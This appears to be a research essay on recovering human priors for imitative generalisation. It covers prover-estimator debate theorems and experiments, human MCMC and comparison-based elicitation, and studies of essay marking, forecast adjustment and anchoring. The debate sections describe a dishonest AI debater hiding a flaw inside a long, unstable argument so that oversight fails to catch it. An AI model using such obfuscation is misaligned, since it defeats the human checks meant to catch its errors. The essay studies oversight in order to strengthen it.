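More recent theory addresses a weakness of debate that Barnes named the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a long argument hides its flaws. For example, a dishonest debater might claim that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two primes. The debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both sides can quickly test that the number is not prime, but finding the factor could take too long for any computer. The honest debater therefore knows that one of the ten claims is false but not which one to challenge.

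*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest debater does not need to know where the flaw in an opponent's argument is. One AI system, the prover, answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims. Another, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. In the next round, the prover splits that subclaim again. After the last round, a person judges the one remaining claim. The prover is rewarded if it correctly predicted the direction of the estimator's errors and penalized if it did not. Rewards are larger in later rounds.

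In the example with the large number, the estimator can reject the argument without finding the flaw. It gives each of the ten subclaims a probability of 0.9 and says that exactly one is false. The prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, so it will probably pick a true subclaim. The estimator's probability for that subclaim is off by only 0.1, so the prover's reward is small.

The estimator has to output a joint distribution here, because the ten separate probabilities would also fit an argument that is probably sound. It does give a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims, which would be enough to tell the two sets of die claims apart, but it can only do this for a few subclaims at once. The bound on its computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is ten.

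#### The stability assumption and the theorem

An honest prover can rely on winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that errors in the subclaims have a limited effect on the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. Suppose that two thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, and the conclusion goes with the majority. To overturn it, a quarter of the favourable studies have to be wrong. If a random quarter are wrong, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4.

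The theorem has two parts. If the prover is able to answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable, honesty gives it an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of subclaims. Whatever the prover does, there is also an estimator that limits its average payoff to

P(the prover's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where more computation by the estimator makes η smaller. A prover that often gives wrong answers will therefore earn less than an honest one. The limit on dishonest provers does not depend on stability, so a false argument still loses on average if it is unstable. The cost of instability falls on true arguments, which may lose as well.

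These results are from the paper's July 2026 version. An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability by the probability of each subclaim given other subclaims. The corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim on its own.

#### Why Z is a difficult case

"Everything in Z is true" is about as unstable as a claim can be. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives ρ as n for a conclusion that needs all of n subclaims to be true. If one subclaim picked at random is false, each has only a 1/n chance of being false, but the conclusion is certain to fail. For a Z with 1,000 claims, ρ is therefore 1,000. Barnes, commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post about the original version, said that the protocol excludes arguments of this kind. The corrected definition allows them, but an honest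 prover may receive almost no reward for them.

Asking whether most of Z is true would produce far more stable answers, but they would not give the prior. A Z with 999 sound instructions could still include one to label any dog on a white background a husky.

Li and colleagues show that better rules can't remove the need for many human judgements. In their protocol, the prover says which subclaims are true, and its opponent can reject the argument for being too sensitive or choose a subclaim to examine. The opponent calculates the probability with which to choose each subclaim, and catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. This guarantee holds for every question, while the earlier one holds only on average. But they prove that any protocol must consult human judgement on the order of ρ^d times if it can only learn about that judgement by asking. To decide with 90% reliability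 whether 1,000 separate claims are all true, a checker would need at least 800 answers.

Shah's halving method would not avoid this. To show that p(Z) is above 10^−24, a debater could argue that the first half has a probability above 10^−13 and the second half, given the first, a probability above 10^−11. Both claims have to hold, so ρ is 2 at each split. After 20 rounds of splitting, ρ^d is about a million, which is the number of sentences in Z. Debate is quicker if the opponent can tell which half is wrong, but in the obfuscated arguments problem it can't.

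*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge needs to inspect very little of a debate. For a calculation with a million elementary steps, about 23 bits are enough. This is consistent with the point above, because the proof limits the judge's effort, not the debaters'. Li and colleagues point out that the original theory of debate relied on an opponent able to work out which subclaims were flawed, and this may be much harder than writing them.

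Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest making arguments more stable by supporting each basic claim with many independent pieces of evidence and letting the majority decide. They reported a proof that stable arguments exist whenever there is enough such evidence. But the judge would need to know that the evidence is independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person could tell this even for three pieces. In both sets of die claims, every pair of claims is independent but the three together are not.

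The protocol also differs from what imitative generalisation needs. The estimator's probabilities are guesses about answers that human judgement would eventually settle, but people may have no settled answer about a prior for the estimator to guess. The UK AI Security Institute lists as an open problem whether the prover-estimator results have counterparts in more explicitly Bayesian methods of oversight.

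#### Training the two systems

The theorem proves that a good estimator exists, but the proof does not give a practical way to train one. It constructs the estimator by a form of gradient descent that requires the true answers at every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that obtaining these answers would take exponential computation. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on overseeing AI systems should focus on learning, since we can know that a judge could certify an answer without knowing how to train a model to find it.

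Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train both systems, using small Llama language models (1 to 8 billion weights) on multiple-choice questions about long passages. Stronger language models stood in for the human judge. The estimator learned from the squared difference between its probabilities and the judge's verdicts, and the prover by reinforcement learning.

Neither improved reliably. The 1-billion-weight estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and its prover behaved much as it had before training. In a sample debate between the 3-billion-weight models, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave them all probabilities near 0.5.

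Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way language models learn, rather than the size of the models, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They list small models and shallow debates among the experiment's limitations, and a prover that can't write relevant subclaims gives the estimator little to learn from. They also didn't test the protocol on obfuscated arguments, the problem it was designed to solve.

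## How can a prior be recovered from comparisons alone?

A judge who can't put a number on a whole library may still be able to say which of two versions is more plausible. Suppose the judge has a rough sense of plausibility, s(h), for each hypothesis h, on a scale whose values don't add up to one. The prior is then p(h) = s(h)/C, where C is the normalising constant, the total of s over all hypotheses. C cancels from the prior ratio of any two hypotheses:

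p(h′) / p(h) = [s(h′)/C] / [s(h)/C] = s(h′) / s(h).

Avoiding C is useful for Z because C would be a sum over every possible library, which is impossible to compute. A search for the best Z can replace the current version with a new one whenever the prior ratio times the likelihood ratio is above one.

### Sampling from a prior with a chain of choices

A search returns a single hypothesis. To recover the whole prior, an analyst can use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that draw samples from a distribution without calculating its normalising constant. The program holds one hypothesis, h, proposes another, h′, and either moves to it or stays where it is. Sanborn and Griffiths, in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, gave that decision to a person. They assumed that the person picks the proposal with probability

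p(h′) / [p(h′) + p(h)].

The program must also be as likely to propose h′ from h as h from h′. Call that probability q. If the chain is at h with probability p(h), the probability that its next step goes from h to h′ is

p(h) × q × p(h′) / [p(h′) + p(h)].

Swapping h and h′ leaves this expression unchanged, so moves from h to h′ are as frequent as moves from h′ to h. Once the chain visits hypotheses in proportion to the judge's prior, it continues to do so.

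For example, suppose a judge gives hypotheses A, B and C prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the program proposes either of the other two with equal probability. In 1,000 trials, the chain should spend about 600 at A. The program proposes B in about 300 of those, and the judge accepts a third of the time, so the chain moves from A to B about 100 times. It spends about 300 trials at B. The program proposes A in about 150 of those, and the judge accepts two thirds of the time, which gives about 100 moves back to A. The analyst can estimate the prior by counting the trials spent at each hypothesis, without asking the judge for any probabilities.

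The chain must also reach this balance from any starting point. *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks* (2024) gives two conditions for a similar chain of human judgements. The chain must be able to get from any hypothesis to any other, and it must not be locked into a fixed cycle. Occasional wild answers from participants are enough to meet the first condition. Neither condition limits how long the chain takes to reach the balance, so analysts discard the early samples.

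It may seem odd to assume that people choose at random in exactly these proportions. Sanborn and Griffiths cite evidence that people often do match their choices to probabilities. Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Gibbs Sampling with People*, offer another justification, in which the judge always picks the option that seems better but the impression varies from moment to moment. If each impression is log p(h) plus random noise with a suitable distribution, the judge picks the proposal with probability

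p(h′)^γ / [p(h′)^γ + p(h)^γ],

where γ is larger when there is less noise. With γ = 1, this is the original rule. With any other value, the chain samples from a distribution proportional to p^γ instead of p.

### Experiments with people

Sanborn and Griffiths tested the method on distributions they had taught people, so they knew the right answer. Participants learned to tell two kinds of cartoon fish apart by height. Ocean fish were equally likely to be any height within a range, while the heights of farmed fish followed a bell curve. Different groups learned different bell curves, with a mean of 3.66 or 4.72 cm and a standard deviation of 1.3 or 3.1 mm. Participants then saw pairs of fish and chose the one they thought came from the farm. In each pair, one fish was the chain's current state and the other was the proposal.

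The average heights in the chains matched the trained averages well. The standard deviations were larger for the groups that had learned the wider curves, but they tended to be too large overall, which could reflect errors in perceiving the fish or a γ below 1. The researchers recruited 50 people and analysed 40. They excluded eight because their chains, begun at different heights, never crossed and so had not converged. The results therefore describe only the people for whom the method seemed to work.

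The fish experiment recovered a distribution over objects, but the same mathematics applies to beliefs about an unknown quantity. *A Bayesian cognition approach for belief updating of correlation judgement* (2020) used it to elicit people's priors for the correlation between two variables. Participants saw two lines showing possible correlations and picked the likelier one, then compared it with a new line close to it. After 100 choices, the mean of the chain gave the prior mean, and the middle 95% of its values gave an interval. Each end of that interval depends on only two or three values, and neighbouring values in a chain resemble each other, so the interval is much less certain than the mean.

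Two-way choices are slow because each provides at most one bit of information. Harrison and colleagues replaced them with a slider that changes one feature of an image or sound while the others stay fixed. A participant moves the slider to the best position, the next participant adjusts another feature, and so on. This is a human version of Gibbs sampling, an algorithm that redraws one variable at a time given all the others. Under the same assumptions about noise, the slider procedure also samples from p^γ.

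In their first study, 422 participants produced colours for eight words, such as "lavender" and "sunset". Some made two-way choices and others used sliders. In a third version, the researchers averaged ten people's slider positions at each step. Another 322 people then rated how well the colours matched the words. Colours made with sliders reached higher ratings sooner than those made with two-way choices, even after the researchers allowed for the extra time a slider takes, and averaging raised the ratings further.

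Harrison and colleagues ran 25 experiments on colours, emotional speech, musical chords and faces, with 5,178 participants in total. In the chord study, 134 people used sliders to make three-note chords more pleasant. The samples clustered at the intervals of Western tuning and at familiar chords such as the major triad, although the sliders allowed any pitch in between. A chain can therefore recover many peaks in a distribution that an analyst would miss by fitting a single smooth curve to a few quantiles.

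However, high ratings do not show that a method has recovered the width of a distribution, because a method that always returned the most typical lavender would score very well. Averaging moves the chain toward typical answers, as Harrison and colleagues intended. For a bell-shaped belief, averaging ten independent answers at each step makes the spread about 3.2 times too small. A prior built from those samples would have about ten times the weight it should.

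### Fitting a score to the choices

An analyst can also collect comparisons in any order and fit a score to them. In the Bradley–Terry model, each hypothesis has a score f(h), and the judge picks h′ over h with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−[f(h′) − f(h)])).

This is the same choice rule as before if f(h) is log p(h) plus any constant. Suppose the judge prefers A to B in two thirds of comparisons and B to C in three quarters. Then A's score exceeds B's by ln 2, and B's exceeds C's by ln 3. The model predicts, without any direct comparison of A and C, that the judge will prefer A to C six times in seven. Setting C's score to zero and taking exponentials gives 6, 3 and 1, and dividing by their total gives prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

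When there are too many hypotheses to compare them all, a neural network can learn to compute the score from a description of each one. Barnes suggests doing this for Z, and cites *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) as an example. Machine-learning researchers call such a network a reward model. When developers only want the answer with the highest reward, doubling every reward doesn't change which answer they get. But imitative generalisation adds the score to a log-likelihood, so doubling every score would turn a prior ratio of 100 between two hypotheses into one of 10,000.

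Fitting a distribution over several continuous quantities is harder because a judge's picks depend on which options were shown as well as on the judge's belief, so they are not samples from that belief. Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2024), in *Preferential Normalizing Flows*, give the example of a judge whose belief is a bell curve and who compares pairs of points drawn evenly from a wide range. The points the judge picks roughly follow the belief's density raised to the power 1/5, so their spread is more than twice that of the belief.

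Their solution uses a normalising flow, a neural network that transforms a simple distribution into a complicated one while keeping its total probability at one. They train it to make the recorded choices probable, with an extra term that favours putting probability on the chosen points. Without that term, the flow may concentrate its probability on a few points or place it in regions where no comparisons were made.

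The method works better when the judge ranks more options at a time. For a crescent-shaped belief about two quantities, the estimate's Wasserstein distance from the truth was 0.70 after 100 comparisons of pairs and 0.11 after 100 rankings of ten options. Ranking ten options takes much longer than choosing between two, so the rankings also require more effort from the judge.

Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how to correct for the flattening exactly. At every point, the slope of the log belief equals the slope of the log density of winners multiplied by a factor τ, which varies from place to place. Their program estimates both from the comparisons and uses them to draw samples from the belief. With 1,000 comparisons per unknown quantity, the distances from the truth were:

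| Simulated belief | Comparisons | Normalising flow | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescent, 2 quantities | 2,000 | 1.37 | 0.37 |
| Bell curve, 4 quantities | 4,000 | 6.12 | 1.40 |
| Mixture of two bell curves, 6 quantities | 6,000 | 2.25 | 1.28 |
| Bell curve, 16 quantities | 16,000 | 5.50 | 5.00 |

The improvement is large for simple beliefs and small for beliefs about 16 quantities. A person taking ten seconds over each comparison would need about 44 hours to answer 16,000 of them. The harder tests also drew the options from a distribution centred on the belief's true mean, which made the task easier. An analyst who doesn't know that mean would often have to show two options that the expert considers absurd. Both papers tested their methods on simulated experts and a language model, so neither shows how well the methods would work with people.

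### How noise changes the recovered prior

If the judge's choices are noisier than the analyst assumes, the recovered prior is too flat. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the analyst assumes it is 1. A prior of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 then comes out as the square roots of those numbers, rescaled to sum to one, or about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. If the choices are more consistent than assumed, with γ = 2, the same prior comes out as about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

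More comparisons would not correct this, because a judge with a prior of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and γ = 0.5 makes each choice with the same probability as a judge with a prior of 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 and γ = 1. Removing the noise would make the prior harder to recover. A judge who always picked the more plausible option would reveal only the order of the hypotheses, which is the same for a prior of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 as for one of 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005.

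The error changes how much weight the prior has relative to the data. Raising the clinician's Beta(4, 9) density to the power 0.5 gives Beta(2.5, 5), which has a weight of 7.5 patients instead of 13. After 12 successes in 20 patients, the posterior mean would be 0.53 instead of 0.48. In the version of the husky example where labellers are more confident with the snow rule, it took 97 photographs of huskies to overcome a prior ratio of 10,000. If noise reduced that ratio to its square root, 100, the snow rule would become the more probable one after 49 photographs.

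An analyst can estimate γ by asking the judge for at least one probability directly. If the judge says that A is twice as probable as B but picks A in only 59% of comparisons, γ is about 0.5. This method requires a few of the numerical judgements that comparisons were supposed to avoid. It also assumes that γ is the same for easy and difficult comparisons.

In their 2025 paper, Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami treat the noise level as known. When they simulated noise more than six times as large as their program assumed, the error for the crescent-shaped belief rose from 0.37 to 0.60, and the errors for two other shapes rose by less. They consider the method relatively robust, but all three shapes were thin crescents or rings with steep edges, and a wrong noise level may matter more for a broad, gently sloping belief.

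Inattention causes a different distortion. *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game* (2023) models a participant's probability of accepting a proposal as a × r + b, where r is the probability the theory prescribes. A judge who answers at random in 10% of trials has a = 0.9 and b = 0.05. This judge picks the less plausible option at least 5% of the time, so a direct comparison cannot show a plausibility ratio above 19 to 1, even if the true ratio is 10,000 to 1.

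### Errors over many edits

Comparisons measure extreme ratios poorly, even when the judge is perfectly attentive. If the true ratio is 10,000 to 1, there is a 91% chance that 900 comparisons will all favour the same option, which shows only that the ratio is large. It is better to find eight intermediate hypotheses, so that each is about 2.8 times as plausible as the one before, and make 100 comparisons at each of the nine steps. If the choice rule holds, the typical error in the overall ratio is then a factor of about two.

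The same approach can compound errors in judgement. Suppose a search reaches its final Z through 100 successive edits and the judge overrates each one by 0.05 in the log of the prior ratio. Each error is only about 5%, but together they add up to 5 in the log, which overstates the prior of the final Z relative to the starting point by a factor of about 148. Errors that vary independently partly cancel, so their typical total grows with the square root of the number of edits. With a standard deviation of 0.5 per edit, the typical total after 100 edits is also 5.

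Independent errors act like a bias when the program keeps the highest-rated edit. Suppose it tries ten equally plausible edits at each step. With the same standard deviation of 0.5, the highest rating is too high by 0.77 on average. After 100 steps the total error is about 77, and Z seems about 10^33 times as plausible as it was at the start, although its true plausibility hasn't increased.

The analyst can check for some of these errors by making a series of edits that ends with the original text, since the ratios should then multiply to one. If the judge favours the newer version by 0.05 in the natural log of the ratio each time, a loop of 100 edits will give a product of 148 instead. But this test can't detect a preference for fluent writing, because any advantage Z gains by becoming more fluent disappears when the text returns to its original form. In a search that keeps making Z more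 fluent, that preference would still favour Z at every step.

### A small edit to a large Z

Comparisons remove the normalising constant, but not the dependence between claims. Suppose an edit replaces the claim z with z′ and leaves the rest of Z, R, unchanged. Since p(Z) = p(R) × p(z | R), the probability of the rest cancels and the prior ratio is

p(z′ | R) / p(z | R).

The judge only has to compare two short claims, but has to compare them on the assumption that everything else in Z is true.

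In the earlier die example, suppose Z already contains the claims that the roll is 1 or 2 and that it is 1 or 3, and an edit changes a third claim from "1 or 4" to "2 or 3". A judge who considers at most one of the other claims at a time would wrongly call the edit neutral. Together, those claims imply that the roll is 1, so the edit replaces a claim that must be true with one that can't be.

People can make this kind of judgement when they can see everything relevant to it. In *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases* (2022), participants saw a 4 × 4 board of red and blue squares with one square covered, and chose the colour that would make the board fit a very simple rule. Another participant then judged a different square, and once all 16 had been judged, the resulting board was one sample from the group's prior over boards. Each person could see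 the other 15 squares at once. With a library, the judge would need someone to find the passages relevant to an edit, including any that matter only in combination.

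## Are people better at judging revisions than at constructing priors?

Ngo doubted people's priors for simple statements and had no idea, even in theory, how anyone could assign a prior to the many big claims in Z. Barnes replied that people would only need to "assess whether some change makes the prior better or worse". She thought this would help a bit, but was unsure how serious the problem was in practice.

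Another commenter on her post, Sanghyeon Seo, gave an example that makes the reply attractive. Suppose 50 soldiers beat 5 in one war and 150 beat 15 in another. Three rules fit both results: the larger army wins, an even-numbered army beats an odd-numbered one, or an army wins if it is exactly ten times as large as its enemy. Few people could assign a prior probability to the first rule, but anyone can see that replacing it with either of the others would be a change for the worse. The choice matters if the next war is 50 against 10, because only the first rule predicts a winner.

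Most changes to a large Z would be harder to judge. For those, Barnes's reply could mean that judging changes takes less work than writing a prior, that people do it more consistently, or that it gives more accurate results. Any one of these could be true without the others. The evidence also covers several tasks, including choosing between two versions, adjusting a proposed number, and rejecting a proposal.

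### Comparing essays instead of marking them

Examiners have tried both comparing and rating the same material. In comparative judgement, they pick the better essay in each pair, and an analyst turns the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) traces the method to Louis Thurstone's 1927 argument that people are better at comparisons than at absolute judgements.

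Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, tested this argument on 150 essays from an English exam taken at 16. Sixteen examiners compared random pairs, and each essay appeared in about 13 comparisons. Another 17 examiners marked every essay out of 40. A comparison took 3.5 minutes on average, while marking an essay took roughly 7 minutes, going by the markers' recollections. Since each comparison covers two essays, examiners judged essays about four times as fast by comparing them as by marking them.

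To measure accuracy, Benton and Gallacher checked how well the scores predicted the same pupils' results in other English assessments. Scores from comparisons predicted these results better than one examiner's marks did, but the comparison scores pooled about 13 opinions per essay. For a fairer test, Benton and Gallacher took the pairs from the real comparisons and chose as the winner whichever essay a given marker had awarded the higher mark. Scores based on these artificial choices predicted the other results about as well as scores from the real comparisons, even though the examiners who made the real comparisons had marked this exam paper before and the 17 markers had not. Benton and Gallacher conclude that the benefit of comparative judgement comes from the number of judgements and the way analysts combine them.

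Comparing did not save time overall either. Each essay took more than 20 minutes of comparisons, for scores about as good as those from two independent markings, which took 14 minutes. Walland and Benton raise the same concern for exam boards, where faster judgements may not make up for judging each essay so many times. If plausibility judgements work like essay marks, pooling many people's numerical ratings of Z could do as well as pooling their comparisons. Ratings would also preserve some information about how far apart two versions are, which comparisons capture poorly.

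Comparing does not seem to make examiners much more consistent with each other. In *Marking reliability studies 2017*, a report for England's exams regulator, Holmes, Black and Morin had 12 to 15 examiners rank 60 answers to each of three history questions, using six or seven sample answers that illustrated different levels of quality. The examiners' rankings had an average correlation of 0.59 with the principal examiner's ranking, compared with 0.57 for ordinary marking, and the difference was not statistically significant. Ranking took about as long as marking. The test may have been slightly unfair to ranking, because most of the examiners who ranked answers were new to the exam paper.

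High consistency can also be misleading. Benton and Gallacher studied comparative judgement in which software chose each pair based on earlier choices. Its reliability coefficient, a measure of internal consistency, was 0.97, compared with 0.72 for random pairs. Yet scores from the random pairs predicted other results better. Choosing pairs adaptively inflates the coefficient. A search for Z would also choose its comparisons based on earlier answers, so a high coefficient would be weak evidence that the judgements were sound.

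Judgements of relative probability can contradict each other. Falconer and colleagues illustrate a method in which an expert compares pairs of sites where a security system might fail, using a scale from 1 to 9. In their example, the expert rates failure at an industrial site as 5 times as likely as in a city centre, and failure in a city centre as 3 times as likely as in the country. Together these ratings imply that failure is 15 times as likely at an industrial site as in the country, but the expert's direct answer is 7, and the scale stops at 9. The method calculates a compromise set of weights from all the answers, so the weights look coherent even though the answers were not.

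### Adjusting a computer's forecast

Companies that supply shops often use software to forecast demand for each product, and demand planners then adjust the forecasts. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made the forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that the planners were too optimistic.

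An earlier working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives figures for three manufacturers and a retailer. The errors below are averages, as a percentage of actual sales, after removing extreme values:

| Adjustment | Error before | Error after | Share in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% | 34.4% |
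| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% | 20.5% |

The average error makes the manufacturers' upward adjustments look more harmful than they were. The median error fell from 20.2% to 17.6%, so some very large errors must have pulled the average up. The retailer's upward adjustments roughly doubled both the average and the median error.

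Small upward adjustments were the least reliable. When the retailer's planners raised a forecast by less than the median amount, sales exceeded the original forecast only 36% of the time, compared with 61% for larger increases. Fildes and colleagues suggest that planners make large changes only when they trust their information and otherwise hedge with smaller ones.

The working paper cites experiments in which people adjusted statistical forecasts despite having no extra information, perhaps because they saw patterns in random variation. In a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor, people kept adjusting even when a display showed that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. In other experiments, adjustments usually helped when people had reliable information about something the forecast omitted, such as an upcoming sales promotion.

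An analyst who asks a clinician to revise a prior could therefore ask for a reason with each change. For example, the clinician might lower an expected success rate because the patients are sicker than those in earlier trials. A feeling that 0.31 should be 0.33 probably isn't a reason to change it. This precaution would be harder to apply in a search for Z, which may consist mostly of small edits that people may judge poorly. The analogy is imperfect, though, because the planners were making their own small changes, while judges of Z would assess changes proposed by a program.

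These studies also compare adjusted forecasts with unadjusted ones, so they don't show how well the planners would have done without seeing a forecast. The software's forecasts were not always a good starting point. At the retailer, repeating the latest sales figure gave smaller errors than the software's forecasts or the adjusted ones. Yet in the working paper, planners generally gave the software's forecast too much weight.

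### Anchoring on the proposal

A revision always starts from a number that someone else proposed, so the person revising may anchor on that number. SHELF orders its questions to limit this effect.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, measured how far people move from a proposed forecast. In their first experiment, 288 people predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real pupils on a national-style maths test from nine facts about each pupil. A statistical model's forecasts had an average error of 17.5 percentiles. One group saw the model's forecast for each pupil before making their own, and could depart from it freely. Their forecasts differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for another group who did not see the model's forecasts.

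The group that saw the forecasts first was also more accurate, and nobody in it had an average error above 28 percentiles. This roughly compares revising forecasts with writing them, but the other group's accuracy figure mixes human forecasts with the model's. Participants in that group had chosen beforehand whether to be paid according to the model's forecasts or their own, and 32% chose the model's. Since people who relied on the model tended to do better, the mixing probably made writing forecasts look more accurate than it was. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the difference between the groups to greater use of the model, not to better forecasting by the participants.

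Anchoring can help or harm, depending on the proposal. Suppose someone's final estimate is

w × (own estimate) + (1 − w) × (proposal).

If the two estimates have independent errors with typical sizes s and t, and neither tends to be too high or too low, the typical error of the final estimate is

√(w²s² + (1 − w)²t²).

With w = 0.5 and a proposal as accurate as the person, the final error is 0.71s, well below the person's own error of s. If the proposal's errors are twice as large as the person's, the final error is 1.12s, and the person would have done better to ignore the proposal. Averaging stops helping when the proposal's errors are about 1.7 times as large as the person's. It also helps less if the two sets of errors are positively correlated.

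People appear to give AI forecasts considerable weight. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants made a forecast, saw advice and then gave a final forecast, which was more accurate on average than the first. When 69 participants saw recommendations from two AI sources, their final forecasts were best described by weights of 0.35 on their own first forecast and 0.37 and 0.28 on the two recommendations. With those weights, if both recommendations were 10 units too high, the final forecast would be 6.5 units higher than if both had been right.

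Showing people the same proposal also makes them agree more without making them better informed. Imagine that five clinicians' best guesses for a success rate range from 0.2 to 0.6. They all then see a proposal of 0.3 and move halfway towards it, so their guesses range from 0.25 to 0.45. The range has halved, but the clinicians have learnt nothing except the proposal. An analyst who took the new agreement as a sign of accuracy would be counting the same proposal five times.

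The width of a proposed prior can also act as an anchor. Suppose a clinician would have given the Beta(4, 9) prior from the treatment example, with a weight of 13 patients, but first sees the narrower Beta(16, 37), with a weight of 53. If the clinician moves each quartile halfway towards the proposal, the resulting prior has a weight of about 23 patients. After 12 successes in 20 patients, the posterior mean is 0.44 instead of 0.48, even though the clinician's prior best guess has hardly changed. Experts' own distributions are usually too narrow already, so a narrow proposal would make that error worse, though a suitably wide one might correct it.

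Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people are more willing to use a model when they can adjust its forecasts. In a second experiment, 816 people chose between using the model's forecasts and relying only on their own. Of those who could not alter the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use them. The share was 71% among those allowed to adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 68% among those allowed to adjust it by only 2. Letting experts edit a statistically derived prior may therefore help analysts get them to take it seriously. But the result also suggests that an expert's approval of an editable prior is weak evidence that they examined it closely, since people accepted the model almost as often when they could make only trivial changes.

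### Rejecting a prior by its predictions

People can also judge a prior by looking at the data it predicts. In a prior predictive check, the analyst draws parameter values from the prior, simulates data from each, and asks the expert whether the results look realistic. The expert doesn't need to understand the parameters. For example, under a flat prior for the treatment's success rate, 29% of simulated 20-patient trials have 15 or more successes. A clinician who has never seen a drug of this type do so well can reject the prior immediately. Under Beta(4, 9), fewer than 1% of simulated trials have a result that good.

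Falconer and colleagues describe ways to turn such reactions into a new prior. In one, the expert judges whether each of a set of simulated datasets could be real. A statistical model learns which parameter values tend to produce acceptable data, and Bayes' rule converts this into a distribution over the parameters. In other versions, the expert compares pairs of datasets or picks from a collection the charts that resemble what they expect. Falconer and colleagues think these methods reduce the statistical knowledge an expert needs, although the usual biases can still affect the answers.

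Asking an expert whether data could be real invites them to accept anything possible, including results they think unlikely. If a clinician accepts everything consistent with a success rate between 0.1 and 0.6, the analyst may end up with a nearly flat prior over that range. Asking which dataset is more realistic avoids this problem.

Checks of this kind are good at exposing priors that are far too wide, because people can readily object to an absurd result. They are less good at exposing overconfidence, because the sign of an overconfident prior is the absence of surprising results. About 6% of 20-patient trials simulated from Beta(4, 9) have 12 or more successes, compared with 1% from Beta(40, 90), which has ten times the weight. If the clinician looks at ten simulated trials, the chance of seeing no such result is 90% under the overconfident prior, but it is also 55% under the wider one.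 The clinician would need to look at many more trials and notice that these results were missing.

### Finding faults in a proposal

The hope that judging is easier than writing also comes from a more general observation that, in some tasks, checking an answer takes far less work than finding it. For example, someone with a calculator can check two proposed factors of a very large number by multiplying them. Nobody can check a newly proposed prior this way, because scoring it requires outcomes that nobody has seen yet.

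Reviewers can still catch certain faults without seeing outcomes. They may notice that a prior assigns some probability to negative success rates, that its author overlooked a relevant trial, or that two claims in Z contradict each other. A success rate that is plausible but too high is harder to catch, because recognizing the error takes the same knowledge as choosing a better one.

An AI critic could help an amplified judge with this by pointing out relevant passages in Z or evidence the judge had forgotten. In forecasting, adjustments worked best when people had reliable information that the original forecast lacked, so a critic that supplied such information would probably help. But a critic that also suggested a number would introduce another anchor. It would be safer if the critic presented evidence first and the judge gave an opinion before seeing any suggested value.

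Judges may also respond to qualities unrelated to plausibility, such as fluent writing. Benton and Gallacher cite research by Pollitt and Murray in which candidates' personalities and physical attractiveness influenced people comparing videos of English speaking tests. Benton and Gallacher checked their own data for a similar bias towards long essays. Very short essays scored poorly, but very long ones did no better than those of average length, and the pattern was much the same for comparisons and ordinary marking. However, each pupil wrote only one essay and had no chance to learn what these examiners liked, whereas in a search for Z, a slight preference for fluent text could add up over many edits.

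### What would a direct test look like?

None of these studies randomly assigned experts to write or revise a prior for the same quantity and then scored both priors against the outcome. Benton and Gallacher come closest to separating the effect of comparing from the effect of the number of judgements, but they studied existing essays. Fildes and colleagues had real outcomes but no forecasts written from scratch. Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned people to see or not see a proposal, but asked for single numbers instead of distributions.

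*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment on AI advice that has several of the parts needed to answer this question. Participants look at a photograph of a face and use a slider, with no starting value, to give the probability that the person is over 21. They then see an AI system's prediction and may revise their answer. The probability they report affects their chance of winning a $6 bonus, under a rule designed to reward honest answers. But because everyone answers before seeing the AI's prediction, the experiment can only measure what advice adds to a person's own judgement, not what happens when people start from a proposal.

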